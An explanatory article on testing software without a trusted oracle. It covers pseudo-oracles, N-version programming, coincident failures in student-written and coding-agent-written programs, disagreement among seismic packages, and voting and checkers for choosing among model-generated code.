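# Using several candidate programs to check each other when no trusted reference implementation exists

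## Testing a program when nobody knows the right answer

To test a program, a tester runs it on some input and decides whether the output is correct. Software engineers call any means of making that decision an oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. An oracle can be a person with a calculator, a list of expected outputs, or a reference implementation, which is another program for the same task that the tester trusts. When none of these is available, the tester can run several untrusted programs for the task on the same inputs and use their agreement in place of a known answer. How reliable that agreement is depends on how often the programs make the same mistake, which researchers have been trying to measure since the 1980s.

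### What an oracle does, and why one may be missing

A test consists of a test input and an expected output, and the expected output may itself be wrong. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) treats an oracle as a rule that decides whether a given program passes a given test. The oracle is sound if every program that passes a test is correct on that test, and complete if every program that is correct on a test passes it. The paper's example of an incomplete oracle expects 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, although the application needs no more precision than that. Unsound oracles are more common. For instance, an oracle that checks only some of a program's outputs will miss a fault that appears only in the others.

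The simplest reason a program has no oracle is that nobody knows the answer. Many scientific and numerical programs are written to find unknown results, so there is nothing to compare their output with. Another reason is the effort required. Somebody could work out the correct output by hand for ten inputs, perhaps for a hundred, but not for a million random ones. The specification may also be missing, out of date or so ambiguous that two competent readers derive different "correct" outputs from it. Staats and colleagues allow for this by defining correctness against an idealised specification, the true requirements, which the written document may fail to capture.

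### A second program in place of the answer

In 1981 Davis and Weyuker proposed testing such programs against a pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently from the same specification, for example by a different team or in a different programming language. The tester runs both programs on the same inputs and looks at where the outputs differ. Unlike a reference implementation, a pseudo-oracle isn't trusted to be right, so when the outputs differ, either program may be wrong. Weyuker's 1982 paper, *On Testing Non-testable Programs*, described the programs that most need this method, which are those written to find an answer that nobody already knows.

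The idea extends to any number of programs. Barr and colleagues' rule is to run k programs on an input, count how many give the most common output, and accept that output if the count reaches a threshold t. If t equals k, all the programs must agree. If t is half of k, rounded up, the rule is a majority vote, except that when k is even it also accepts an output that exactly half the programs give.

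Engineers of safety-critical systems were already doing something close to this. In N-version programming, separate teams write N versions of a program, all the versions run side by side in the working system, and a voter passes on the output that most of them give. Engineers can also compare the versions' outputs during testing. Susan Brilliant and John Knight examined this practice, which they called comparison testing, in an appendix to the NASA report *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987). The appendix reviews earlier projects that used it. Two teams, one at the firm Babcock and Wilcox and one at Berkeley, had written versions of a nuclear reactor protection system, and an automatic monitor compared them. In another reactor project, comparison came after all other checks and still found 18 errors, about 14% of all those detected. The developers of the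 Airbus A310's slat and flap software did not test individual modules, because they considered the two versions the most stringent test of each other.

These reports are encouraging, but they are weak evidence. Each project had only two versions, and where engineers did no other testing, nobody could say which faults the comparison had missed.

### What a comparison can show

When two programs, A and B, run on an input with exactly one correct output, they agree if both are right. If only one is right, they disagree, and the tester learns that something is wrong. If both are wrong, which is called a coincident failure, their outputs may still differ, in which case the tester investigates and can find both faults. But if both give the same wrong output, called a shared wrong answer, they agree just as they would if both were right, so comparing them on that input cannot expose the failure.

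When a tester compares programs, a disagreement can show that at least one is wrong, but agreement can mean either that all are correct or that all are wrong in the same way. Staats and colleagues call a comparison unsound wherever the programs share a wrong answer. A comparison can also be incomplete, meaning that it flags correct programs, because some tasks have more than one acceptable output. Two correct numerical programs may also differ in the last decimal places, so someone has to choose a tolerance.

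Two programs are enough to detect a fault, but deciding which output is right takes more than comparing them. An aircraft computer with two versions can hand control to a backup whenever their outputs differ, without identifying which version failed. In testing, a disagreement starts an investigation. In the Babcock and Wilcox project, the engineers went back to the original requirements to find out which program was wrong.

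When nobody is going to settle a disagreement by hand, some rule has to choose an output. The usual rule is to take the output that most of the programs give, which is useful only with at least three programs. The vote is right only if the correct programs outnumber any group that shares a wrong answer, a condition that isn't needed to detect a disagreement. Suppose two programs return 7, a third returns 9, and the right answer is 9. Comparing the outputs reveals the disagreement, but the vote picks 7 and marks the only correct program as faulty.

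### Three programs that each fail one time in ten

Suppose three programs each give a wrong output on 10% of inputs, and assume for now that they fail independently, meaning that one program's failure on an input doesn't change the chance that the others fail on it. All three then fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of inputs, and exactly two fail on 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7%. A majority vote is right on the remaining 97.2%, compared with 90% for a single program. Checking whether the outputs disagree detects failures even more reliably. At least one program is wrong on 27.1% of inputs, but a failure can go undetected only on the 0.1% where all three fail, and only if their wrong outputs match.

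Now suppose instead that every failure comes from one sentence in the specification, which all three programmers misread in the same way. Each program still fails on 10% of inputs, but all three now fail on the same inputs and give the same wrong outputs. Comparing the programs therefore reveals no failures, and the vote is right on 90% of inputs, as often as one program alone.

Real cases can fall anywhere between the two extremes. The table gives expected counts per 1,000 inputs for both extremes and for a mixture where half of each program's failures come from the misreading and the other half are independent.

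| Source of the failures | All three right | One wrong | Two wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 729 | 243 | 27 | 1 |
| Half independent, half a common misreading | 808 | 135 | 7 | 50 |
| One common misreading | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Each program has a 10% error rate in every row, so the tester cannot tell from individual error rates which row applies. Counting disagreements does not settle it either. Disagreements fall from 270 to 142 to none as the vote gets worse, so a tester with no oracle could easily mistake the last row for the best of the three.

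In an experiment with 27 independently written programs, coincident failures were much more frequent than independence would predict, but two faults seldom caused failures on exactly the same inputs. Brilliant and Knight therefore modelled the effect of partial overlap. In their model, a random input triggers a fault in program A with probability p, and program B gives the same wrong output on a fraction r of those inputs, called the overlap ratio. Comparing the two programs exposes the fault with probability (1 − r)p per input, so the expected wait is 1/((1 − r)p) inputs, compared with 1/p for a perfect oracle. This is the worst case because it assumes that B's own fault never shows up separately. If it did, somebody would repair it and the overlap would disappear.

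Comparison testing needs twice as many inputs as a perfect oracle to catch a fault when the overlap ratio r is 0.5, and fifty times as many when r is 0.98. When r is 1, it never catches the fault. For a fault that causes a failure on one in a million inputs, a perfect oracle needs about 3 million random inputs to have a 95% chance of catching it, while comparison needs about 6 million at the lower ratio and 150 million at the higher. These numbers are more manageable than they look because a machine can do the comparing, and Brilliant and Knight concluded that comparison testing is nearly as powerful as an ideal oracle unless r is very close to 1. Their model assumes that someone tracks down and correctly repairs each fault as soon as a disagreement reveals it.

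They also objected to an earlier analysis by Saglietti and Ehrenberger, which assumed that two versions are less likely to fail identically than to disagree. The assumption is reasonable when testing begins, but comparison testing removes the faults that cause disagreements and leaves the others in place. As testing continues, identical wrong answers therefore make up a growing share of the remaining failures. A voter in the finished system cannot mask the faults that cause them.

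### When a language model writes the candidates

The early projects stopped at two versions because each one took a whole team to write. A language model removes that obstacle, since it can produce a hundred candidate programs from one problem statement by sampling, which means generating an answer repeatedly with some randomness in the choice of words. The question remains whether the versions are independent or, as *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) puts it, converge on the same latent defects. Separate teams were at least made up of different people, whereas samples from one model share their training data and their tendencies in interpreting a specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found programs from the same model to be highly similar. If a model tends to misread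 a specification in a particular way, the same error may well appear in most of the hundred programs.

The standard way of scoring such programs comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled program is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is. In practice, "correct" means passing all of a problem's tests. To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n of samples, count the c that pass, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible draws of k samples from the n that contain no correct program.

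If 50 of 200 samples pass, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.95. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same example but gives 0.94 for pass@10. That value comes from the simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.25)^10, which Chen and colleagues warn against because it is biased.

A high pass@k means that a correct program is somewhere among the k samples, but it doesn't identify which one. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of k samples. In their results, one version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems with a single sample and 77.5% when the tests were used to choose from 100 samples. Choosing the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token (a word or piece of a word) solved 44.5%. Much of the later work on comparing candidate programs is an attempt to close that gap with a better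 selector, a rule for picking which program to trust when the tests are not available.

These percentages refer to HumanEval, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues released with the paper. It has 164 hand-written Python problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each. With so few tests, HumanEval is an unsound oracle. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) notes that scores dropped by up to 8% when other researchers added tests to HumanEval. The paper's own benchmark, also called LiveCodeBench, takes its problems from programming contests. It had 511 problems at publication, with about 17 tests each. Every problem carries its release date, so evaluators can use only problems newer than a model's training data.

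HumanEval and LiveCodeBench no longer distinguish between the strongest current models. CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark scores, lists HumanEval as saturated. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a results page with a top score of 90.52%, has stopped adding new models. Both benchmarks are still hard enough to show differences between methods with older or smaller models.

Agreement between programs can be used to train a model as well as to select a finished program. In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule gives each of the model's answers a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. For code, the obvious reward is one for passing all the tests and zero otherwise. If there are no trusted tests, the majority output can serve as the expected answer, which is then called a pseudo-label. With this reward, the three programs from the earlier example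 that share a misreading of the specification would each receive the full reward on the 100 inputs in every 1,000 that they all get wrong, and a fourth program based on the correct reading would receive nothing on those inputs.

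## The Launch Interceptor programs: 27 by people, 48 by coding agents

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Brilliant and Knight later drew on their 27 programs. Earlier projects could not have answered the question. In the reactor project at Babcock and Wilcox and Berkeley, for example, the engineers assumed an output was correct whenever both programs gave it, so they could easily have missed an error that both programs made.

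Forty years later, Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, replacing the programmers with language models that can write, run and correct code by themselves. Both experiments used a reference implementation to count failures. A tester who relies on a pseudo-oracle has no reference implementation, but the counts let us work out what that tester would have missed.

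### The task and the 27 programs

The program decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Its input is a list of up to 100 points in a plane, which represent radar echoes, and parameters such as lengths, radii and areas. The program checks 15 geometric conditions. One is true if two consecutive points lie farther apart than a given length, and another if three consecutive points cannot all fit in a circle of a given radius. Several conditions repeat these checks for points that have a set number of other points between them in the list. A 15 × 15 table in the input specifies how to combine the conditions in pairs, and the program launches only if all the combinations that matter are true.

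Knight and Leveson compared 241 output bits: a 15 × 15 array of true-or-false values, a list of 15 more, and the launch decision. They counted a failure if any bit was wrong or the program crashed.

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, wrote the 27 programs in Pascal, under instructions not to discuss the work. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification, which came from an earlier experiment, to remove ambiguities found there. Each student received 15 inputs with their expected outputs. Each finished program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

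Knight and Leveson ran the passing programs on one million random inputs and checked the outputs against a 28th program, which had already run on several million test cases. They also gave all the programmers the same function for comparing real numbers, accurate to six significant digits, so that harmless rounding differences would not count as failures.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656. (Ron and colleagues write that 24 of the 27 programs had failures, but the original table lists 21.) On 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. Exactly two failed on 551 of these inputs, three on 343, and four to eight on 361.

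### How many coincident failures to expect by chance

Some coincident failures would occur even if the programs failed independently, so the 1,255 needs something to be compared with. Let p₁, p₂, …, p_N be the failure rates of the N programs. Under independence, the chance that no program fails on a random input is the product of their chances of success:

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

For program i to be the only one that fails, its factor (1 − pᵢ) in this product has to become pᵢ. Adding up the results for all the programs gives the chance of exactly one failure:

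P₁ = P₀p₁/(1 − p₁) + P₀p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + P₀p_N/(1 − p_N)

The chance that two or more programs fail on the same input is P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁, so the expected number of coincident failures over n inputs is n × P_more. If the 27 programs failed independently, their failure rates would give about 981,165 inputs with no failure, 18,708 with one, and 127 with more than one in a million inputs. The observed number of inputs with more than one failure was about ten times the expected 127.

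To find out whether luck could explain the gap, Knight and Leveson divided it by the standard deviation that the count would have under independence. If K is the observed number of coincident failures, then

z = (K − nP_more) / √(nP_more(1 − P_more))

The standard deviation is about 11, and z is 100.51. Independence is rejected at the 99% level, which requires only a z above 2.33. A group led by Dave Eckhardt at NASA later reached the same conclusion with 20 other programs.

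A large z is strong evidence that the failures are not independent, but it is a poor measure of how much the programs have in common. An input adds one to K whether two programs or eight fail on it, and even if their wrong outputs are all different.

### Why separate programmers fail on the same inputs

The students had not copied from each other. Every common fault that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them.

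Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on only 37, because the rest of their code was different, but the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles themselves, which can give a different result when precision is limited. This mistake caused up to 206 failures in a single program, but it made two or more programs fail together on only eight inputs.

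Different mistakes can also make programs fail on the same input. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that many of the faults behind the coincident failures looked unrelated, and that some were in entirely different parts of the programs. The same kind of input triggered them.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a mathematical account of how this can happen. Imagine everyone who might write the program, and let θ(x) be the share of them whose programs would fail on input x. Later papers, such as Popov and Littlewood's *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, speak of the "difficulty" of an input. If two programmers are picked at random, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

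P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The mean of θ is the failure rate of an average program, so the first term on the right is the probability that two programs both fail if their failures are independent. The variance is the excess over that probability, and it is never negative and is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Programmers can therefore work in complete isolation and still produce programs that fail together more often than they would independently, because some inputs are harder than others.

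Suppose that every program is correct on the same 99% of inputs, and that 30% of programs fail on each of the remaining inputs. An average program then fails on 0.3% of inputs. If failures were independent, an average pair of programs would both fail on 0.0009% of inputs, but in this example they both fail on 0.09%, a hundred times as many. In Knight and Leveson's data, squaring the average failure rate gives about 0.5 joint failures per million inputs, but the average pair of programs failed together on 13 per million.

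Adding programs to the vote makes a correct majority more likely on inputs that fewer than half of all programmers would get wrong, and less likely on inputs that more than half would get wrong. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of difficulty, so they worked through invented distributions. In one of them, the average program failed on about 2 inputs in 10,000, and the vote needed 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion. Five would have been enough if the programs had failed independently.

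Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model and argued that developing the programs in deliberately different ways might make the combined system more dependable.

### The repetition with coding agents

Ron and colleagues tried to get that kind of variety from five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). This gave 69 configurations, and each tried once to write the program. The agents worked from the original specification and received the same kind of help as the students, with 15 examples and the function for comparing real numbers.

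After a screen of 200 random tests, 48 programs remained. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 did not deliver the required program, five produced a program that crashed and four produced one that gave a wrong output. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a Python reference implementation, which they had checked with 82 separate tests. They found no failures in 27 of the programs, including all 11 from OpenAI's Codex. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs.

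At least two programs failed on 429 inputs. If failures were independent, the expected number would be 115.36, so z is 29.20. When Ron and colleagues analysed each language separately, they found 419 coincident failures in each. The expected numbers were 23.97 for Python, 4.91 for Rust and 2.70 for Pascal, giving z values between 81 and 253. The pooled z is lower mainly because adding programs raises the expected count, while an input on which many programs fail still counts only once.

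Most of the failures came from conditions 9 and 14. Both depend on whether three points fit in a circle of a given radius, so the program needs the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many of the programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same for a triangle with no obtuse angle, but for a flat triangle the circumcircle can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit in a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, a program with this error wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

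Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That is doubtful for the circumcircle error, because the specification clearly asks whether the points can be contained "within or on a circle", and the programs used a geometrical shortcut that doesn't test this. The explanation fits conditions 3 and 10, which concern angles, better. A program can measure the angle at a point on either side. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it can change the result in borderline cases when numbers are compared to six digits. The reference implementation measured one side and the programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the other, so the experiment counted failures where both readings may be defensible.

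Both experiments used a single small task, so their failure rates may not carry over to other programs. A study of twelve models on 224 problems provides broader evidence of how often model-written programs fail together.

### What a comparison of outputs would have missed

Both experiments counted how often programs failed on the same input, whether or not their wrong outputs matched. Comparing outputs misses a failure only when the programs give the same wrong output, so the counts of coincident failures are an upper limit on what a tester would have missed.

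Mark Joseph, one of the critics from the University of California, Los Angeles, raised this distinction as an objection, arguing that a voting system produces a wrong result only if the failing programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has also failed if it produces no result when one is needed. That is a good answer for an aircraft in flight, but Joseph's distinction matters for a tester.

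Some evidence suggests that the true number of shared wrong answers was close to the limit. Every output bit is either true or false, so two programs that get exactly the same bits wrong must give identical outputs. Knight and Leveson also repeated their vote one bit at a time, which would have given the correct result whenever two failing programs were wrong in different bits. The results did not change, which suggests that programs that failed together usually got at least one of the same bits wrong. They may still have differed in other bits, and a comparison of all 241 bits would have detected those differences.

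The table gives averages over all pairs and triples of programs, calculated from the counts in the two papers. The two experiments drew their random inputs differently, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| Average number of inputs per million | 27 student programs | 48 agent programs |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 702 | 387 |
| Both programs in a pair fail | 13 | 57 |
| At least two programs in a triple fail | 37 | 131 |
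| All three programs in a triple fail | 1 | 20 |

A tester who compared all the programs at once would have noticed every failure that the reference implementation revealed. No more than eight of the 27 student programs failed on the same input, so at least 19 always gave the correct output. Of the 48 agent programs, 27 never failed, so any wrong output would also have differed from at least 27 correct ones.

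When people have to write the programs, having only two is more realistic. In an average pair of student programs, at least one program failed on about 1,392 inputs and both failed on 13, so comparing them would have missed at most 1% of the inputs with a failure. For an average pair of agent programs, the numbers are 718 and 57, so a comparison would have missed at most 8%. The agent programs were more reliable on average and had a much lower z, but comparing two of them could have missed a larger share of their failures.

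The averages also hide the most important pairs, those that failed on exactly the same inputs. Of the 1,128 pairs of agent programs, 121 did so. Since 16 programs form 120 pairs, these were probably one group of 16 programs with identical failures and one separate pair. If the wrong outputs in such a pair also match, the overlap ratio is 1 and comparing the two programs cannot expose the fault. Such exact matches were rare among the student programs. Program 20 failed on all 323 of program 8's failing inputs, but also on 613 others. A tester would have found the faults in program 20 through those 613 inputs, and repairing them could then have exposed program 8.

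A tester who picks two of the agent programs at random might see them agree on all one million inputs. The 27 programs without failures form 351 pairs that would agree this way, and up to 121 other pairs would agree because they share a fault. So up to about a quarter of the pairs in perfect agreement could be wrong in the same way, and the tester could not tell which.

Choosing programs in different languages would not have helped. About 11% of the pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, whether or not the two programs were in the same language. Choosing programs from different agent systems would have helped a little, lowering the share from 15% to 10%.

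### Voting still reduced the failures

Despite these results, Ron and colleagues found that combining programs reduced failures. They formed all 17,296 possible triples from the 48 programs and counted a triple as failing on an input whenever at least two of its members failed. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a triple. The share with no failures rose from 56% of programs to 68% of triples (11,844). The worst triple failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst program. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

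The published totals also show where the improvement came from. They are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing together on the same 419 inputs and two others failing together on 10 more. That would account exactly for the 5,452 triples that had any failures, since 5,406 contain at least two of the 18 and another 46 contain the separate pair. On this reading, the 419 shared inputs account for 157 of the average program's 387 failures, and voting reduces those only to 131. Almost all of the remaining 230 are failures that no other program shared, and voting removes all of these unshared failures. One very bad program accounts for 218 of the 387.

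Voting helped the student programs more. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that an average triple of Knight and Leveson's programs failed 19 times less often than an average single program. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average triple would have failed about 640 times less often.

Les Hatton argued in 1997 that, because of gains like this, a developer with a fixed budget does better to pay for several ordinary programs than for one excellent one, and that the advantage grows as the programs improve. Littlewood and colleagues tested the second claim by removing the least reliable of the 27 programs one at a time. The gain from voting fell to a factor of 7 with four programs removed, then rose to 59 with ten removed. In Eckhardt's NASA experiment, however, the gain ranged from a factor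 of 2 to 64 and tended to be smaller under test conditions where the programs were more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that developers could not know in advance whether extra programs would be worth their cost, because nobody could yet measure how strongly the programs' failures depended on each other or predict how that would change as the programs improved.

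## Nine seismic packages that should have agreed

Both interceptor experiments compared small programs and had a reference implementation to check outputs against. *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?* (1994), by Les Hatton and Andy Roberts, compared nine commercial packages for processing seismic data, each about 750,000 lines long, without one. The packages disagreed far more than expected. Some of the disagreement came from faults, but correct programs can also give different outputs, so a tester without a reference implementation has to work out which differences come from faults.

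### The experiment

In a marine seismic survey, a ship sends sound into the seabed and records the echoes. Software turns the recordings into a picture of the rock layers, which companies use to decide where to drill for oil and gas. Nobody knows what the correct picture is. Hatton points out in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method* that even drilling a well does not reveal it, because the drilling disturbs the rock.

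Over 20 years, rival companies had written about 15 large seismic packages, all in Fortran and from the same or similar published specifications. They kept their code secret from each other, so the packages were independent even though no one had planned an experiment.

In the comparison that Hatton (1997) describes in *The T-Experiments*, the packages processed the data in a series of steps, each working on the output of the one before. Fourteen steps used published algorithms, and Hatton and Roberts compared the packages' data after each of them. They tested another 20 algorithms on side branches, using only part of the data, because each company had its own variant of these. A 46-page document fixed the order of the steps and the value of every setting a user could choose.

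They scaled the data so that the largest value was 1, then measured how far each package's values lay from the average across packages. A person could see a difference in the picture once it reached about 5%.

| Point in the main sequence | Spread between the packages |
|---|---|
| After reading the tape and converting the number format | about 0.001% |
| Fourth comparison point | about 8% |
| Sixth to tenth points, after heavy computation | about 30–100% |
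| After a step that compresses the data | about 20% |
| Fourteenth point, where the geologist sees the picture | about 100% |

The close agreement at the start showed that the packages had received the same data and that the comparison software worked. By the end, agreement had fallen from six significant figures to one or two. Geologists needed about three to place a well, and Hatton estimated that the differences could put a $20 million well in the wrong place.

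### What the developers found

Some faults were easy to recognise. Throughout the data, one package's values were one or two time steps earlier or later than another's, as happens when a program reads the item next to the correct one in a list. Hatton and Roberts corrected these shifts before calculating the differences, so the table excludes their effect.

Several times, they also reported an obvious discrepancy to the package's developers. Each time, the developers found a fault, and correcting it removed the discrepancy. All these faults had been in the packages for some time, although every company had a quality system and a written testing policy.

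Each repair brought the packages' results closer together, but Hatton later noted that nobody could say what they were converging to. If all nine packages had contained the same fault, repairing their differences would have left it in place.

Trusting the best package would not have worked either. One package was consistently poor, but the package furthest from the rest changed from step to step. The outputs also formed distinct groups, so there was not always a single consensus with a few outliers.

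The 1994 abstract calls the disagreement "nonrandom", and Wilson (2021), in *How Reliable is Scientific Software?*, takes this to mean that developers of different packages make similar mistakes. That may be true, but Hatton's evidence is that the differences tended to follow the patterns in the underlying data. This is a problem for a different reason, because an error that follows the rock layers can be mistaken for a real geological feature.

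### Were the differences all faults?

Hatton blames software faults for the disagreement, partly because of an earlier test in which one package ran on different machines with different compilers. The package's outputs agreed to four significant figures, so hardware and compilers could not explain why the nine packages agreed to only one or two.

However, that test kept the program the same. Two correct programs for one algorithm may add numbers in a different order or stop a repeated calculation at a different point. Some seismic steps solve equations in which a tiny change in the input can cause a large change in the solution, and the difference carries into every later step. The repairs show that faults caused some of the disagreement, but nobody measured how much nine correct packages would have differed.

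Part of the disagreement seems to have had other causes. Disagreement was two to seven times worse in the side branches than in the main sequence, and the companies' variants of the side-branch algorithms were intentionally different.

Wilson also describes a 2019 comparison by Malik and colleagues of five programs that process sonar echoes from the seafloor. The developers provided intermediate results, which differed widely as soon as the programs had read the raw data. The seismic packages had agreed almost perfectly at that stage. Malik and colleagues traced some differences to the calculations and others, which more debugging would not remove, to different assumptions about the underlying science.

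### Two correct programs, two different branches

Rounding can make correct programs take different branches, even when their programmers agree on the science. Suppose a controller divides the measured pressure in a tank by the permitted pressure, then opens a valve fully if the result is greater than 1 and keeps it shut otherwise. On one input, program A computes 0.99999 and sets the valve to 0%, while program B computes 1.00001 and sets it to 100%. Both computed ratios are as accurate as the specification requires, and either action is acceptable so close to the limit.

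Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that nobody can guarantee that separately written programs will make such comparisons the same way. A tolerance on the final output does not help, because by then the small difference has become a large one. A tolerance wide enough to accept both 0% and 100% would accept every valve setting.

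Putting the tolerance inside the programs only moves the boundary where they can disagree. If they treat every value within 0.001 of the limit as equal to it, 0.99999 and 1.00001 lead to the same action, but the valve now opens at 1.001, and 1.00099 and 1.00101 fall on different sides. Rounding to three decimal places moves the boundary to 1.0005. The interceptor programs shared a function that compared numbers to six digits, and they still disagreed on borderline angles.

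No rounding rule can solve this. The textbook chapter *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues* gives Brilliant and colleagues' theorem about rules that turn neighbouring whole numbers into the same shorter number. Such a rule must give 1 and 2 the same result, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, and so on. It therefore gives every number the same result, which makes it useless for comparing anything with a threshold.

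With three programs and one threshold, at least two take the same branch. Those two can then split at a second threshold, leaving three different outputs and no majority even though no program has failed. The split can also last if the programs store information. For example, one program may mark a sensor as failed and ignore it from then on, while another keeps using it.

How often this happens depends on the application. If the pressure ratio is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and the two programs always differ by 0.00002, the threshold falls between their values on one input in 100,000. That gives about ten false alarms in a million random inputs. *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance* (Vouk and McAllister, 1990) describes a procedure in which any difference larger than the tolerance starts a search for faults in all the versions, so each false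 alarm can take a lot of work.

Brilliant and colleagues proposed that each program report when a value comes close to a threshold, so that the voter can ignore its output. A tester could also set those inputs aside. But somebody has to add this reporting to every program, and the tester loses the inputs that would reveal a misplaced threshold.

### Choosing a tolerance

For outputs that vary smoothly, a tolerance works if it is the right size. If it is too small, harmless rounding differences look like faults. If it is too large, two different wrong answers count as the same, and the comparison misses a failure it could have caught.

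A tolerance also makes it harder to count votes. Suppose three programs return 1.00, 1.04 and 1.08, and the tolerance is 0.05. The first two agree and the last two agree, but the first and last do not, so it is unclear whether all three belong to one majority. Rounding avoids this by putting every output in exactly one group. *Semantic Voting* (2026), a method for choosing among model-written programs, rounds decimal numbers to six places before comparing them. Two almost equal numbers can still round to different values, so the method can put correct programs in different groups.

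### When a task has several valid outputs

Some tasks have more than one correct answer, even with exact arithmetic. If two routes between a pair of towns are tied for shortest, a shortest-path program may return either. A program that looks for one root of an equation may find a different root depending on where it starts. Pullum, in *A new adjudicator for fault tolerant software applications*, calls the lack of a way to handle such cases one factor limiting the practical use of N-version programming.

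When a problem has several valid outputs, a vote can select a wrong answer even if most of the programs are correct. Suppose 60 of 100 programs are correct but divide equally between four valid outputs, while 20 programs share one wrong answer. The wrong answer wins with 20 votes, because each valid output gets only 15.

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a programming contest. The program has to replace each question mark in a string with a letter so that the letters of a second string appear in order in the result. If the inputs are "??" and "a", both "aa" and "ab" are valid. About 7% of the programs GPT-4o wrote were correct, while 23% shared the same wrong behaviour. The shared mistake would therefore win a vote among the programs even if all the correct ones agreed, and its lead would grow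 if they gave different valid answers.

If programs must match on every input, one harmless difference is enough to separate two of them. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) therefore chooses the program whose outputs agree most often with those of the others. This helps when correct programs differ on a few unusual inputs, but much less when most inputs have many valid answers.

### Ways to compare such programs

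One remedy is to convert every output to a standard, or canonical, form before comparing them. If a task asks for a set of names in any order, the tester can sort each list alphabetically. This takes little work, but it requires a simple way to turn one valid output into another, which doesn't exist for two different shortest paths. The tester could instead ask for the shortest path that comes first alphabetically, but that is a harder task, and a program that solves the original one may fail it.

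A program that lists every valid answer also has only one correct output. Dai and colleagues ask the model for such programs and check them against programs for a reversed version of the problem. They then use a listing program that passes the check to select an ordinary solution. In their tests, this was the only method that consistently handled tasks with several valid outputs. But the lists can become enormous. There are 51 valid strings for "??" and "a", but about 46 trillion with ten question marks.

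Programming contests usually use a checker, a program that reads the input and a contestant's output and decides whether the output is valid. For a shortest path, the checker can confirm that every step follows a real road and add up the distances, but it also needs the shortest possible distance. Without a reference implementation, the candidate programs can vote on that number, since all the shortest paths have the same length. The vote can still be wrong, but programs that find different shortest paths no longer count as disagreeing.

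Someone has to write a checker for each task. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides them for its collection of contest problems and lists seven earlier datasets without custom checkers, including HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. If such a dataset stores only one of several valid outputs, an exact-match test rejects correct programs that produce a different one.

A model can write the checker, but the checker may also be wrong. In the question-mark problem, a program may also report that no solution exists. GPT-4o's checking rule failed to test that claim properly 73% of the time, so it accepted both a correct program and the most common wrong one. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) has a model review and repair each checker after writing it. *AutoCode* (2025) generates three checkers, tries them on 40 test cases and keeps the best, while *CodeHacker* (2026) repeatedly attacks a checker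 and revises it. But the tester lacks both the reference solution that AutoCode uses to get correct outputs for its test cases and the oracle that CodeHacker's procedure requires.

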